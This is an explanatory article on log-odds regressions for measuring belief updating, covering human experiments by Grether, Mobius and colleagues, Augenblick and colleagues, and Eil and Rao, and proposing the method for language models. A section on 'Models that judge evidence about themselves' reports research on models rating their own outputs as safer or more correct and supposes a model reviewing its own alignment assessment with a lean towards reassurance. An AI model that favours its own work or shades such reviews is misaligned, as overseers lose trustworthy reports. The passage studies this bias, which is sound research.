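# Log-odds regressions for testing whether language models weigh favourable and unfavourable evidence differently

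## What does the regression measure, and how are its coefficients read?

A log-odds regression of belief updating compares how a person or machine revises a probability with how Bayes' rule would revise it. The economist David Grether introduced the basic form in 1980, in experiments on how people judge probabilities. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) extended it to give good news and bad news separate weights, and applied it to students receiving feedback on an intelligence test. The same regression can be applied to a large language model, which can state a probability when asked. Researchers have applied parts of the method to such models, but no published study appears to have fitted the full version, with separate weights for favourable and unfavourable evidence, to a model's answers.

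An experimenter asks for a probability, supplies a piece of evidence of known reliability (a signal), and asks again. For example, a language model has written some code and gives a 60% probability that it works. The experimenter then shows it the verdict of an automatic checker that is right 75% of the time, and the model gives a new probability. Every probability in the analysis refers to the outcome that is favourable to the person or model under test, here that the code works, so good news should always raise the probability. A signal's valence is whether it is favourable or unfavourable to that person or model.

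### Bayes' rule as addition

The probability given before the evidence is the prior, and the probability given after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule is a theorem that determines the posterior from the prior and the reliability of the evidence. The rule is simplest when written in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

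The evidence enters through its likelihood ratio: how much likelier the signal is if the favourable outcome is true than if it is false. The checker passes 75% of working code and 25% of broken code, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a fail has a ratio of 1/3. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A pass turns odds of 1.5 into 4.5, which is a probability of 81.8%. A fail turns them into 0.5, or 33.3%.

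Taking natural logarithms of both sides replaces the multiplication with a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + L

Here the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), and L is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive for favourable signals and negative for unfavourable ones. Log-odds are zero at 50%, about 0.41 at 60% and about −0.41 at 40%. A pass adds ln 3, about 1.10, to the log-odds, and a fail subtracts the same amount. The signal strength is the absolute value of L, so it is ln 3 for both.

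A signal of a given strength should move a belief by the same amount in log-odds wherever the belief starts, but not in percentage points. From 60%, a Bayesian rises 21.8 points after a pass and falls 26.7 after a fail. From 90%, the gap is wider, with a rise of 6.4 points and a fall of 15. Comparing percentage points would therefore make a perfect Bayesian who starts above 50% look biased towards bad news.

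Signals can also differ in strength for reasons unrelated to bias. For example, a lenient checker might pass 90% of working code and half of broken code. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and a fail has a ratio of 0.2, so a Bayesian should move nearly three times as far, in log-odds, on a fail as on a pass. Dividing each movement by its own L removes this difference, and the regression does the same across many answers at once.

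### The pooled and the split regression

Actual answers rarely land on the Bayesian figure. The pooled regression attaches a coefficient to each part of the sum and estimates both coefficients from the data:

posterior log-odds = δ × prior log-odds + β × L + error

The prior weight δ measures how much of the earlier belief carries over into the new one. It cannot be estimated from questions whose priors are all 50%, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The evidence weight β measures how far the answers move in response to the signal, as a fraction of the Bayesian update. At β = 0.5, a signal worth 1.10 moves the log-odds by 0.55. The error term captures random errors in individual answers.

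The split version gives each valence its own evidence weight:

posterior log-odds = δ × prior log-odds + β_F × L (favourable signals) + β_U × L (unfavourable signals) + error

Each update uses only one of the two evidence terms. L is negative for unfavourable signals, so a positive β_U lowers the belief. Under Bayes' rule, δ = β_F = β_U = 1. The asymmetry is the difference β_F − β_U, which is positive when favourable signals move beliefs more than unfavourable signals of equal strength. Mobius and colleagues write β_F and β_U as β_H and β_L, for signals of high and low ability.

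Some studies of language models use similar equations with fewer free coefficients. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, multiply the sum of prior and evidence by a single coefficient. This forces δ and β to be equal, so the equation cannot separate neglect of the prior from neglect of the evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, subtract the prior log-odds from the posterior log-odds and compare the difference with L, which fixes δ at 1. Their main measure is the correlation between the two quantities, but they also report the slope, which is comparable to β. A model that always updated by exactly half the Bayesian amount would have a correlation of 1 and a slope of 0.5. Neither study has separate terms for favourable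 and unfavourable evidence.

### Patterns of coefficients

The table lists the main patterns, each with illustrative values and the answers they produce in the checker example, starting from 60%.

| Pattern | Condition | Values of δ, β_F, β_U | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | δ = β_F = β_U = 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 81.8% | 33.3% |
| Conservative | β_F = β_U < 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 72.2% | 46.4% |
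| Over-reacting | β_F = β_U > 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 88.6% | 22.4% |
| Base-rate neglect | δ < 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 78.6% | 29.0% |
| Favourable asymmetry | β_F > β_U | 1, 1.25, 0.75 | 85.6% | 39.7% |
| Unfavourable asymmetry | β_F < β_U | 1, 0.75, 1.25 | 77.4% | 27.5% |
| Conservatism with favourable asymmetry | β_U < β_F < 1 | 1, 0.370, 0.302 | 69.3% | 51.8% |

Terminology varies between fields. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) call an evidence weight below 1 under-inference and one above 1 over-inference, and they write the prior weight as α. They also use the equation in reverse, prompting language models to update with chosen coefficient values so that the models imitate various kinds of human decision-maker.

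A single updater can fit more than one row. In an experiment on how narratives affect people's beliefs, *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found a prior weight significantly below 1 and an evidence weight significantly above its Bayesian benchmark. Participants gave too little weight to their prior beliefs and too much to the new evidence. A regression with one shared coefficient for the prior and the evidence would have averaged the two errors and might have shown neither.

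Base-rate neglect can be mistaken for a difference in how an updater weighs good and bad news. In the table, where the prior is 60%, it lowers both answers, to 78.6% and 29.0%, which looks like pessimism. From a prior of 40%, the same coefficients raise both answers above the Bayesian ones, to 71.0% after a pass instead of 66.7%, and to 21.4% after a fail instead of 18.2%. In both cases the updater shrinks the prior towards 50% before applying the evidence. But an analyst who had only the two answers from the 60% prior, and who fixed δ at 1, would compute a β_F of about 0.82 and a β_U of about 1.18. That is a sizeable unfavourable asymmetry, even though the updater treats the two kinds of signal identically. Estimating δ freely, from priors on both sides of 50%, avoids this error.

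The last row uses the weights that Mobius and colleagues estimated for their students, with δ set to 1 for simplicity. A pass adds 0.370 × 1.10, or about 0.41, to the prior log-odds of 0.41. The total of 0.81 corresponds to 69.3%. A fail subtracts 0.302 × 1.10, or about 0.33, which leaves 0.07, or 51.8%. Both figures are closer to the prior than the Bayesian answers of 81.8% and 33.3%.

The asymmetry is much harder to see, because the belief rises 9.3 points on good news and falls only slightly less, 8.2 points, on bad. If both weights were 0.336, their midpoint, the belief would rise 8.5 points and fall 9.1, so the asymmetry makes the rise larger than the fall instead of smaller. It also keeps opposite signals from cancelling completely. After one pass and one fail, a Bayesian is back at 60%, but these weights lead to 61.8%, and each further pair of opposite signals adds another small increase.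 Still, the midpoint weight is below 1 by about ten times the gap between the two weights, so an analyst has to measure conservatism before testing for asymmetry.

### What "belief" means here

In this regression, a belief is a probability that a model reports or that an experimenter computes from its outputs. Calling it a belief does not imply consciousness, conviction or any other inner state. Farmer and colleagues likewise treat the probabilities they collect strictly as observed outputs.

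A reported probability is a number the model writes when asked for one. Imran and colleagues instead compute probabilities from the chances a model assigns to possible continuations of a text. In one item, they compare the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence in which the speaker prefers reading social observers. They also take the likelihood of that sentence from the model, so a slope of 1 in their test means that the model is consistent with itself, even if it is wrong about readers of Austen. With the checker, the benchmark is external because the experimenter knows L. Imran and colleagues caution that token probabilities may be a poor proxy for whatever guides a model's actions.

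Reported numbers raise a similar doubt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave several models 16 differently worded requests each about the same uncertain fact. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models. In those models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of other answers, but it had much less in weak models. This supports using stated probabilities with strong models, at least for one-off judgements of this kind. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

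The numbers must also satisfy the basic axioms of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models mostly meet this requirement when they give all their numbers in one conversation, but frequently fail to when the numbers come from separate conversations.

A model's stated probabilities may be coherent but on the wrong scale. For example, a model might multiply all its log-odds by some factor k (0 < k < 1) when reporting them, so that it reports 60% where its decisions fit a more extreme probability. If the underlying probabilities follow Bayes' rule exactly, the reported posterior log-odds equal the reported prior log-odds plus k × L. The regression then returns δ = 1 and β = k, the same coefficients as for a model that reports accurately but updates too little, so the two cases can't be distinguished from stated probabilities alone. But uniform shrinkage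 cannot by itself produce a difference between β_F and β_U, because it affects both kinds of signal equally.

### Models that judge evidence about themselves

The difference between β_F and β_U matters in practice because developers already ask models to assess work in which the models might be said to have a stake. Coding agents, for example, review their own code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment" in an alignment assessment, a report on whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model in such a role gave full weight to reassuring findings and half weight to worrying ones, its conclusions would lean towards reassurance even if every finding were accurate, and more evidence would not necessarily correct this.

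*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a related bias. Models tend to judge the same action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presents it. The effect was very weak when the prompt only stated who the author was. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Because this test relied on a stated label, it could have missed most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues describe.

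Both tests compare ratings of a fixed item under different attributions. Neither records a prior or supplies a signal of known strength, so neither can be used to estimate β_F or β_U. A model could rate its own code too highly at first and then weigh each test result correctly, or start with a fair estimate and discount every failure.

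## What does the regression show about people who have no stake in the answer?

People misweigh evidence even when they have no reason to prefer one answer. Psychologists and economists showed this in experiments with balls, chips and cards, where subjects may earn money for accuracy but don't benefit more from one outcome than the other. The coefficients from these experiments are the baseline for any claim that good or bad news has a special effect.

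### Urns and bingo cages

The standard task uses two containers whose contents everyone knows. In 1995, Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether used two bingo cages, A and B, with different proportions of balls marked N and G. A die rolled out of the subjects' sight determined which cage was used, for example cage A if it showed 1 or 2. The experimenter drew six balls from that cage, returning each before drawing the next, and the subjects said which cage they thought the balls came from. The die sets the prior and the proportions set L, so the experimenter can calculate the Bayesian answer exactly. Neither cage is favourable to anyone, so the analyst picks either one and calculates all log-odds for it.

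Suppose cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. The prior for A is 1/3, and the sample contains four Ns and two Gs. The sample matches the contents of cage A, but the likelihood ratio for A over B is only about 1.4. Multiplying by the prior odds of 0.5 gives posterior odds of 0.70, or a probability of 41% for A, so a Bayesian chooses cage B, while someone who goes by resemblance chooses A.

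### Two errors that looked like opposites

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and others ran similar tasks with bags of poker chips. People revised their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern Edwards named conservatism. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported what looked like the reverse. They described a person and asked whether he was more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer. People judged mostly by how well the description fitted the profession and gave too little weight to how many engineers and lawyers there were. Kahneman and Tversky called this way of judging the representativeness heuristic.

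Grether doubted that verbal descriptions could settle the matter, because an experimenter can't control how much information a reader takes from them. According to *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025), he argued in 1978 that using actual balls in urns would remove this difficulty. In *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (Grether, 1980), he reported his experiment and restated the psychologists' prediction as a special case of a general rule. The rule raises the likelihood ratio to the power β and the prior odds to the power δ, then multiplies them. Taking logarithms gives the pooled regression. If people use the representativeness heuristic, they should give the prior too little weight compared with the evidence. Grether confirmed this prediction for subjects who lacked experience with the task or had no financial reason to be accurate. The evidence for the other subjects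 was less clear.

A person can make both errors at once because the prior and the evidence have separate exponents. For example, someone with δ = 0.6 and β = 0.7 might receive a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3. From a prior of 50%, a Bayesian moves to 75% but this person only to 68%, which looks like conservatism. From a prior of 10%, a Bayesian moves to 25% and this person to 37%, which looks like overreaction. The evidence weight is 0.7 in both cases, but in the second, underweighting the low prior raises the answer by more than underweighting the evidence lowers it.

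Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that when people move too little from the prior (conservatism), a single answer doesn't show whether they overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. An experimenter has to vary the prior and the signal separately to find out.

A choice between cages shows only which side of 50% a belief falls on. In the example with four Ns, a subject who follows Grether's rule without error picks cage A only if β is more than about twice δ. Doubling both weights would change none of this subject's choices, so they show the ratio of the weights but not their size. In a similar experiment in 2009, Charles Holt and Angela Smith asked for probabilities directly, which lets researchers estimate each weight separately.

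People can do well in these tasks even if their probabilities aren't close to Bayesian. With a 50% prior, for example, anyone with a positive evidence weight makes the same choice as a Bayesian, whether that weight is 0.3 or 3. Mu and colleagues reanalysed the data from El-Gamal and Grether and from Holt and Smith before giving the same tasks to versions of ChatGPT. They measured efficiency, which is a subject's chance of picking the correct cage divided by a Bayesian's chance. Human efficiency was above 96% in both sets of experiments, although a substantial share of subjects relied too heavily on either the prior or the sample.

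Grether's later experiments, reported in *Testing Bayes rule and the representativeness heuristic*, produced three times as many nonsensical or incoherent answers when he did not pay subjects for accuracy, though most subjects in both groups answered reasonably. He recommended statistical methods that a few absurd answers can't distort, since a single reported probability of 99.9% has log-odds of almost 7 and can greatly change a fitted line.

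### Weak signals and strong signals

In 2019 the economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed such experiments and combined their results. His survey includes 500 experimental conditions, from 21 papers, in which people judged between two possibilities using symmetric signals, which are equally reliable in both directions. He concluded that under-inference, an evidence weight below 1, was by far the more common error, and found that it was more severe for stronger signals.

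That last finding suggests that the weight might rise above 1 if the signals were weak enough. The existing experiments could not show this, because none that gave people a single symmetric signal had used one that was right less than 60% of the time (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*).

In an online experiment with 500 people, a computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed one card from it. One deck held more diamonds and the other more spades, so the card's suit was evidence about which deck it came from. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, partly to make the exact proportions hard to work out. Across questions, the signal strength took 16 values between 0.02 and 3.00, corresponding to signals that are right 50.5% to 95% of the time.

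Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and stronger cards moved people more, but the size of the movement varied too little. People treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The switch from over-inference to under-inference came at signals that are right 64% of the time. A simple curve fits the averages well:

evidence weight = 0.88 × (signal strength)^−0.24

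Under Bayes' rule the exponent would be 0 and the weight would always be 1. The table gives the weights on this curve and the answers that someone with those weights would report from a prior of 50%. From that prior, the Bayesian answer equals the signal's reliability.

| Signal is right | Signal strength | Evidence weight | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 2.25 | 51.1% |
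| 55% | 0.20 | 1.29 | 56.5% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.09 | 60.9% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.86 | 72.0% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.73 | 83.2% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.68 | 88.1% |

The over-inference is large as a ratio but tiny in percentage points. A weight of 2.25 on the weakest signal is an error of about half a point, while a weight of 0.68 on the strongest is an error of 7 points. A weight estimated from very weak signals is therefore sensitive to rounding. Augenblick and colleagues checked whether people simply disliked answering 50%, and found that 96% of those who saw an uninformative card answered exactly 50%.

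Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is. Someone with no idea of its strength would do best to assume a typical value. If that person treated every card as having a strength of 0.58, the value at the switching point, they would overreact to a 55% card, which has a strength of 0.20, and underreact to a 90% card, which has a strength of 2.20. Most people have a rough idea of the strength, so they move their estimate only part of the way towards the typical value. Consistent with this account, the researchers found that the pattern was stronger among people whose weights varied more from question to question, among those who scored lower on a short reasoning test, and in the earlier rounds of the experiment.

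A related idea comes from Cade Massey and George Wu, who published experiments on it in 2005. As Augenblick and colleagues summarise it, people overreact to a signal relative to the environment that produces it. With the cards, people would focus on the suit and give too little weight to the make-up of the decks, so they would treat weak and strong cards similarly. But people may neglect several features of a problem at once. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, presents a model in which ignoring one feature produces this pattern but ignoring more than one may not. The curve from the card experiment is therefore a poor guide to very different kinds of evidence.

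Other results from the same research support this caution. When the two suits carried different amounts of information, the exponent fell from −0.24 to −0.44, so the weight depended even more on strength. People also reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, so an evidence weight measured with single test results may be too high for several results presented together.

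The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 basketball fans the calculated chance that a team would win, then told them whether the next shot went in and asked for a new probability. A basket near the end of a game is much stronger evidence about the result than the same basket early on. The fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, compared with estimates from historical games. The researchers found similar patterns in betting and stock-option prices, but had to infer the strength of that news from the time remaining.

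### The prior weight also varies

The card experiment used only 50% priors, so it could not measure δ, the weight people give the prior. In 2024, Augenblick and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied the prior by adding decks, so that the green deck's probability was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. They estimated δ at 0.98 in one specification and 0.94 in another, which is mild base-rate neglect. Allowing for it hardly changed the evidence weights. But when they fitted each signal strength separately, they found significant base-rate neglect with strong signals and none with weak ones.

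Uninformative signals can distort the prior weight in a different way. *Fooling Yourself* included an urn task in which white balls were equally likely under both possibilities, so drawing one should not have changed anyone's answer. Participants changed their answers after 63.6% of these draws on average, and the mean change across all such draws was about 10 percentage points. Some went back to exactly 50%, discarding the evidence from earlier draws. L is zero for a white ball, so the evidence term vanishes and a return to 50% counts as a prior weight of 0. A regression that included many such draws could show strong base-rate neglect in people who use their priors properly whenever the evidence is informative. The card experiment could not have detected this behaviour, because returning to 50% looks the same as not updating when someone starts at 50%.

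### One β is an average over signal strengths

Since the evidence weight depends on signal strength, the β from a pooled regression depends on which strengths the experimenter chose. A person who follows the fitted curve exactly and always starts from 50% would have a β of 1.13 in an experiment with equal numbers of 55% and 60% signals, but 0.75 in one with equal numbers of 75% and 90% signals. The first experimenter would conclude that this person overweights evidence, and the second that the person underweights it.

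The regression's β is an average of the person's weights that favours strong signals, because ordinary least squares, the usual method of fitting the regression, gives each signal an influence proportional to the square of its strength in log-odds. A 90% signal therefore has about 120 times the influence of a 55% one. In a mixture of equal numbers of the two, the person's weights are 1.29 for the 55% signals and 0.73 for the 90% signals. Their mean is 1.01, but the regression returns a β of 0.73. For the same reason, Benjamin's conclusion that under-inference dominates holds for the fairly strong signals that researchers had mostly used, and not for evidence in general.

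An evidence weight different from 1 is therefore normal in people who don't care about the answer. The average participant gave a playing card a weight of about 0.68, so a similar weight on a 95% reliable test of someone's own ability wouldn't by itself show pride or anxiety. Neither would a weight above 1 when the evidence is weak. To attribute any part of the departure from 1 to a stake, an experimenter needs a neutral control: the same task, with signals of the same strength, about an outcome that doesn't matter to the person. Without this control, a difference in strength between good and bad news could be mistaken for an asymmetry in how the person treats them.

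People in the card experiment misjudged how strong the evidence was, but did so about equally in both directions. If they had given more weight to evidence for the green deck than to evidence against it, they would have put its probability above 50% on average. The average was only 50.3%, with a standard error of 0.2 points. This result applies to people who start at 50%. *Fooling Yourself* also found confirmation bias, a stronger response to evidence that agrees with an existing opinion, so even a neutral task can produce unequal weights once people lean towards one answer. A neutral control therefore has to match the main task's priors as well as its signal strengths.

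## How did economists first separate good news from bad news?

To test whether people weigh evidence differently when they have a stake in the answer, researchers need evidence of known strength about something those people care about. Surveys in which people rate themselves don't provide this. Mobius and colleagues cite a 1981 survey in which 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median, but perfect Bayesians could give similar answers. Suppose that half of all drivers are unsafe, that only unsafe drivers have accidents, and that a fifth of unsafe drivers have had one so far. The 90% of drivers with clean records should then each put the probability that they are safe at 56%.

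Psychologists' experiments on credit and blame have a similar weakness. In a typical one, people taught a student and then explained the student's results, crediting their own teaching for good results and blaming the student's lack of effort for bad ones. But someone already sure of being a good teacher could give both explanations without revising any belief. Mobius and colleagues therefore recorded beliefs before and after each piece of feedback, and set the reliability of the feedback themselves.

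### The quiz and the two robots

In April 2005, 1,058 undergraduates at a large private university completed the experiment online. Each student had four minutes to answer up to 30 questions like those in IQ tests. In one, students had to find the number that relates to 6323 as DEVIL relates to LIVED (3236, the digits in reverse). They earned 25 cents for each point and lost a point for each wrong answer. The quiz had nine versions, and the favourable outcome was to score in the top half of those who took the same version. Because a student could only be in the top or bottom half, a single probability describes their whole belief about the outcome.

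The students gave this probability before and after the quiz. They then received four reports, one at a time, each placing them in the top or bottom half, and gave a new probability after each report. To explain how reliable the reports were, the experimenters described two robots, Wise Bob and Joke Bob, who were equally likely to supply any report. Wise Bob always told the truth and Joke Bob answered at random, so a report was right 75% of the time. L was therefore ln 3 for a favourable report and −ln 3 for an unfavourable one.

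A rule that Mobius and colleagues call the crossover mechanism gave students a financial reason to answer honestly. Each student stated their chance of being in the top half as a percentage, and the computer drew a random percentage. If the computer's number was higher, the student won $3 with a probability equal to that number. Otherwise, the student won $3 if their own score was in the top half. Suppose a student believes their chance of being in the top half is 60% but answers 80%. If the computer draws 70%, the student has a 60% chance of the prize instead of a 70% chance. If the student answers 40% and the computer draws 50%, the student has a 50% chance instead of a 60% chance. The honest answer is therefore best for anyone who prefers a higher chance of $3 to a lower one, however they feel about risk.

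### The estimated weights

A quarter of the students moved their probability in the wrong direction at least once, for example by lowering it after a favourable report, and another 13% never changed their answer. Mobius and colleagues left both groups out of their main analysis, which reduced the sample to 656. The regressions use the 612 of these who never answered 0% or 100%, because the log-odds of those answers are infinite.

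The table gives the estimates for all four rounds together. It includes instrumental-variables estimates, which correct for errors in the reported priors, and estimates that keep the students whose beliefs moved the wrong way or not at all.

| Sample and method | Updates | δ | β_F | β_U | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample, least squares | 2,448 | 0.924 | 0.370 | 0.302 | 0.068 |
| Main sample, instrumental variables | 2,448 | 0.963 | 0.371 | 0.294 | 0.077 |
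| Wider sample, least squares | 3,996 | 0.888 | 0.264 | 0.211 | 0.053 |
| Wider sample, instrumental variables | 3,996 | 0.977 | 0.273 | 0.174 | 0.099 |

Students in the main sample kept nearly all of their prior belief and moved about a third as far as Bayes' rule required. The weights did not rise steadily from round to round, so practice does not seem to have corrected the conservatism. The asymmetry was positive in every round, at 0.079, 0.021, 0.031 and 0.091, but statistically significant only in the first and the last. Across all rounds, it had a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the true weights were equal) below 0.001.

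Leaving out a third of the participants could have distorted these results. An unchanged answer counts as a weight of zero and a change in the wrong direction counts as a negative weight, so dropping students who gave such answers raises both estimates. In the wider sample, the least-squares weights are between a quarter and a third lower, but the ratio of β_F to β_U is almost the same, at 1.25 instead of 1.23. The exclusions made the students look less conservative than they were, but did not create the asymmetry.

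A simpler comparison needs no regression. A Bayesian's belief should rise by 12.3 points if it starts at 80% and the report is favourable, and fall by the same amount if it starts at 20% and the report is unfavourable. Mobius and colleagues matched students in this way across the whole range of priors and found that favourable reports tended to move beliefs more.

They also looked at the 224 students who received two favourable and two unfavourable reports. A Bayesian would have ended at the starting belief, but these students' probabilities rose by an average of 4.8 points. This roughly matches the regression, since an asymmetry of 0.068 applied twice would move a belief of 50% to about 54%. Each student had a 21% chance of receiving this mixture, which implies about 223 students among all 1,058 participants but only about 138 among the 656 in the main analysis. The comparison therefore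 appears to include the students whom the main analysis left out.

Mobius and colleagues' description of the size of the asymmetry also doesn't match their table. They write that a favourable and an unfavourable report together had 26% of the effect of a favourable report alone. The net effect of such a pair is the difference between the two weights, 0.068, which is 18% of the favourable weight of 0.370. With instrumental variables the share is 21%. Dividing the instrumental-variables difference, 0.077, by the unfavourable weight, 0.294, gives 26%, so that figure is how much larger the weight on good news was than the weight on bad news.

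All these figures come from the 2011 working paper. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2022, Mobius and colleagues again report both asymmetry and conservatism. They add that changes in people's beliefs affected whether they entered a competition, to a similar extent in more and less biased people. This suggests that people who update with a bias do not correct for it when they make decisions.

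### Why someone might gain from both biases

In the theory that Mobius and colleagues propose, conservatism and asymmetry work together. A person has either high or low ability and receives a long series of signals about it. At some unpredictable time, they can pay to make an investment that succeeds only for people of high ability. They also enjoy believing that their ability is high. Before the first signal, they choose a starting belief and the weights β_F and β_U, then apply Bayes' rule with those weights to every signal. This choice is a modelling device, and nobody has to make it consciously.

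If the belief brings no enjoyment, the best weights are both 1, because accurate beliefs lead to the best investment decisions. Mobius and colleagues prove that if the belief does bring enjoyment and there are enough signals, the best β_F is larger than the best β_U and both are below 1.

For example, if signals are right 75% of the time, a person of low ability receives, on average, one favourable signal for every three unfavourable ones. If β_F is three times β_U, the signals cancel out, and the person's belief stays near its starting point instead of sinking towards zero. A person of high ability receives, on average, three favourable signals for every unfavourable one, so their belief still rises.

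Asymmetry alone would lead to costly investments. With weights of 3 on favourable signals and 1 on unfavourable ones, a single favourable signal would raise a low-ability person's belief from 50% to 96%, and they would then invest at almost any price. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the same signal raises it only to 58%. After 20 signals in the typical proportions, the belief is back at 50%, while a high-ability person's has reached about 99%. The small weights keep the low-ability person's belief steady enough to avoid the worst mistakes, and the ratio between the weights stops it from declining. Conservatism without asymmetry would not achieve this, since it would also slow learning for people of high ability.

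In the model, the best belief for the person of low ability balances their enjoyment of a higher belief against the losses from bad investments, which grow as the belief rises. For example, if the price of the investment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the person gives enjoyment half as much weight as investment returns, the best belief is 25%. That is well above the truth but low enough to keep the person out of expensive investments.

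The theory predicts the direction of the students' biases but not their size. The best weights approach the three-to-one ratio as the number of signals grows, but the students received four reports and had a ratio of about 1.2.

The theory also predicts that people with low confidence will prefer not to learn the truth, because it would destroy a belief they enjoy. Mobius and colleagues tested this without the regression at the end of the experiment, by asking students how much they would pay for $2, and for $2 together with a private email revealing which half they were in. About 9% offered less for the money and the email than for the money alone. Less confident students were more likely to do so, although most students at every level of confidence did not.

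### The same task about a robot

Some or all of this could still be ordinary error. A student who thought the reports were right only 60% of the time would move by ln 1.5 instead of ln 3, a weight of 0.37. That equals the estimated weight on good news, without any vanity. If the biases came from weak reasoning, students who did well on the quiz should have come closer to Bayes' rule, but Mobius and colleagues found no significant difference in either weight between the top and bottom halves of scorers.

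For a more direct test, they used a neutral control. A month later they invited 120 of the students to repeat the updating task, this time about a robot, and 78 did. The experimenters told each student the probability that their robot was a high performer, which they had set within a few points of the student's own confidence after the quiz. For example, a student who had answered 63% got a robot with a 65% chance of being a high performer. If the robot and student were in the same half, the robot's reports came in the same order as the student's had. The experimenters compared only students who saw identical reports in both tasks, and fixed δ at 1.

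| Students included | Observations | β_F and β_U for self | Asymmetry | β_F and β_U for robot | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least once, never the wrong way | 160 | 0.426, 0.330 | 0.096 | 0.788, 0.686 | 0.102 |
| Also those who never moved | 248 | 0.349, 0.241 | 0.108 | 0.576, 0.477 | 0.099 |
| Everyone | 480 | 0.252, 0.161 | 0.091 | 0.310, 0.155 | 0.155 |

In the strictest sample, students gave reports about the robot roughly twice the weight they had given reports about themselves. The card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues suggests a weight of about 0.86 for a neutral signal that is right 75% of the time. The weights for the robot are fairly close to 0.86, while those for the students themselves are far below it. This is good evidence that most of the conservatism came from something particular to judging oneself.

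The evidence on asymmetry is much weaker. The 160 observations come from only 20 people, who each made four updates about themselves and four about the robot. With so few people, the test cannot reject equal weights for either task (p = 0.30 for self and 0.45 for the robot). The asymmetry was also no smaller for the robot (0.102) than for self (0.096). Mobius and colleagues describe it as reduced because they look at the ratio of the weights, which falls from 1.29 for self to 1.15 for the robot. One reason to use the ratio is that it stays the same if people misjudge the strength of all the reports by the same factor. But when everyone is included, the ratio rises from about 1.6 for self to 2.0 for the robot, and the asymmetry for the robot is statistically significant (p = 0.03).

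The doubling of responsiveness also disappears when all students are included. Students moved in the wrong direction more often in the follow-up than in the original task, which lowers the robot weights and could hide a real difference. Still, the finding about conservatism holds only for students who never moved in the wrong direction.

The tasks also differed in other ways. Students had formed their own impression of how they did on the quiz, but the experimenters told them the robot's chances, and people may be readier to revise a number they were given. The robot task always came second. It also may not have been entirely neutral, because if the crossover mechanism worked as before, a student was somewhat more likely to win $3 when the robot was a high performer. That small stake may not matter much, since *Belief updating* found no asymmetry in an experiment where the news concerned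 only money. That experiment is one of several later studies that did not find the effect.

### Ranks in intelligence and beauty

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied the same question with a different design. Their participants estimated how they ranked against others in a group in intelligence and in beauty. The evidence was a series of comparisons, each showing whether the participant ranked above or below another member. In the neutral control, participants estimated the rank of a number on a card.

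Participants were paid for accuracy under the quadratic scoring rule, which deducts an amount proportional to the square of the error.

Mobius and colleagues point out that this rule rewards honesty only in people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk can avoid the largest deductions by giving less extreme answers. The crossover mechanism removes that incentive.

The strength of the evidence from a comparison with another person depends on everything the participant believed about their own rank beforehand. Suppose a group of ten is ranked from 1 (best) to 10, and a participant considers all ten ranks equally likely. Someone in the top half is 3.5 times as likely to beat another randomly chosen member as someone in the bottom half, so news of a win improves a Bayesian's average estimate from 5.5 to about 3.7. Another participant is sure of ranking fourth, fifth or sixth,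 with equal probability. For that person, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, and the same news improves the average estimate only from 5 to about 4.9. L therefore can't be fixed at a known value of ln 3 for every piece of news.

Eil and Rao instead compared each participant's revision with the one Bayes' rule required. They measured, separately for good and bad news, how closely the revisions followed Bayes' rule and how much they scattered around it. Revisions were closer to Bayes' rule and far more predictable after good news than after bad news. After bad news, participants took little account of how strong the evidence was and became averse to further information. In the neutral control, the direction of the news made no difference.

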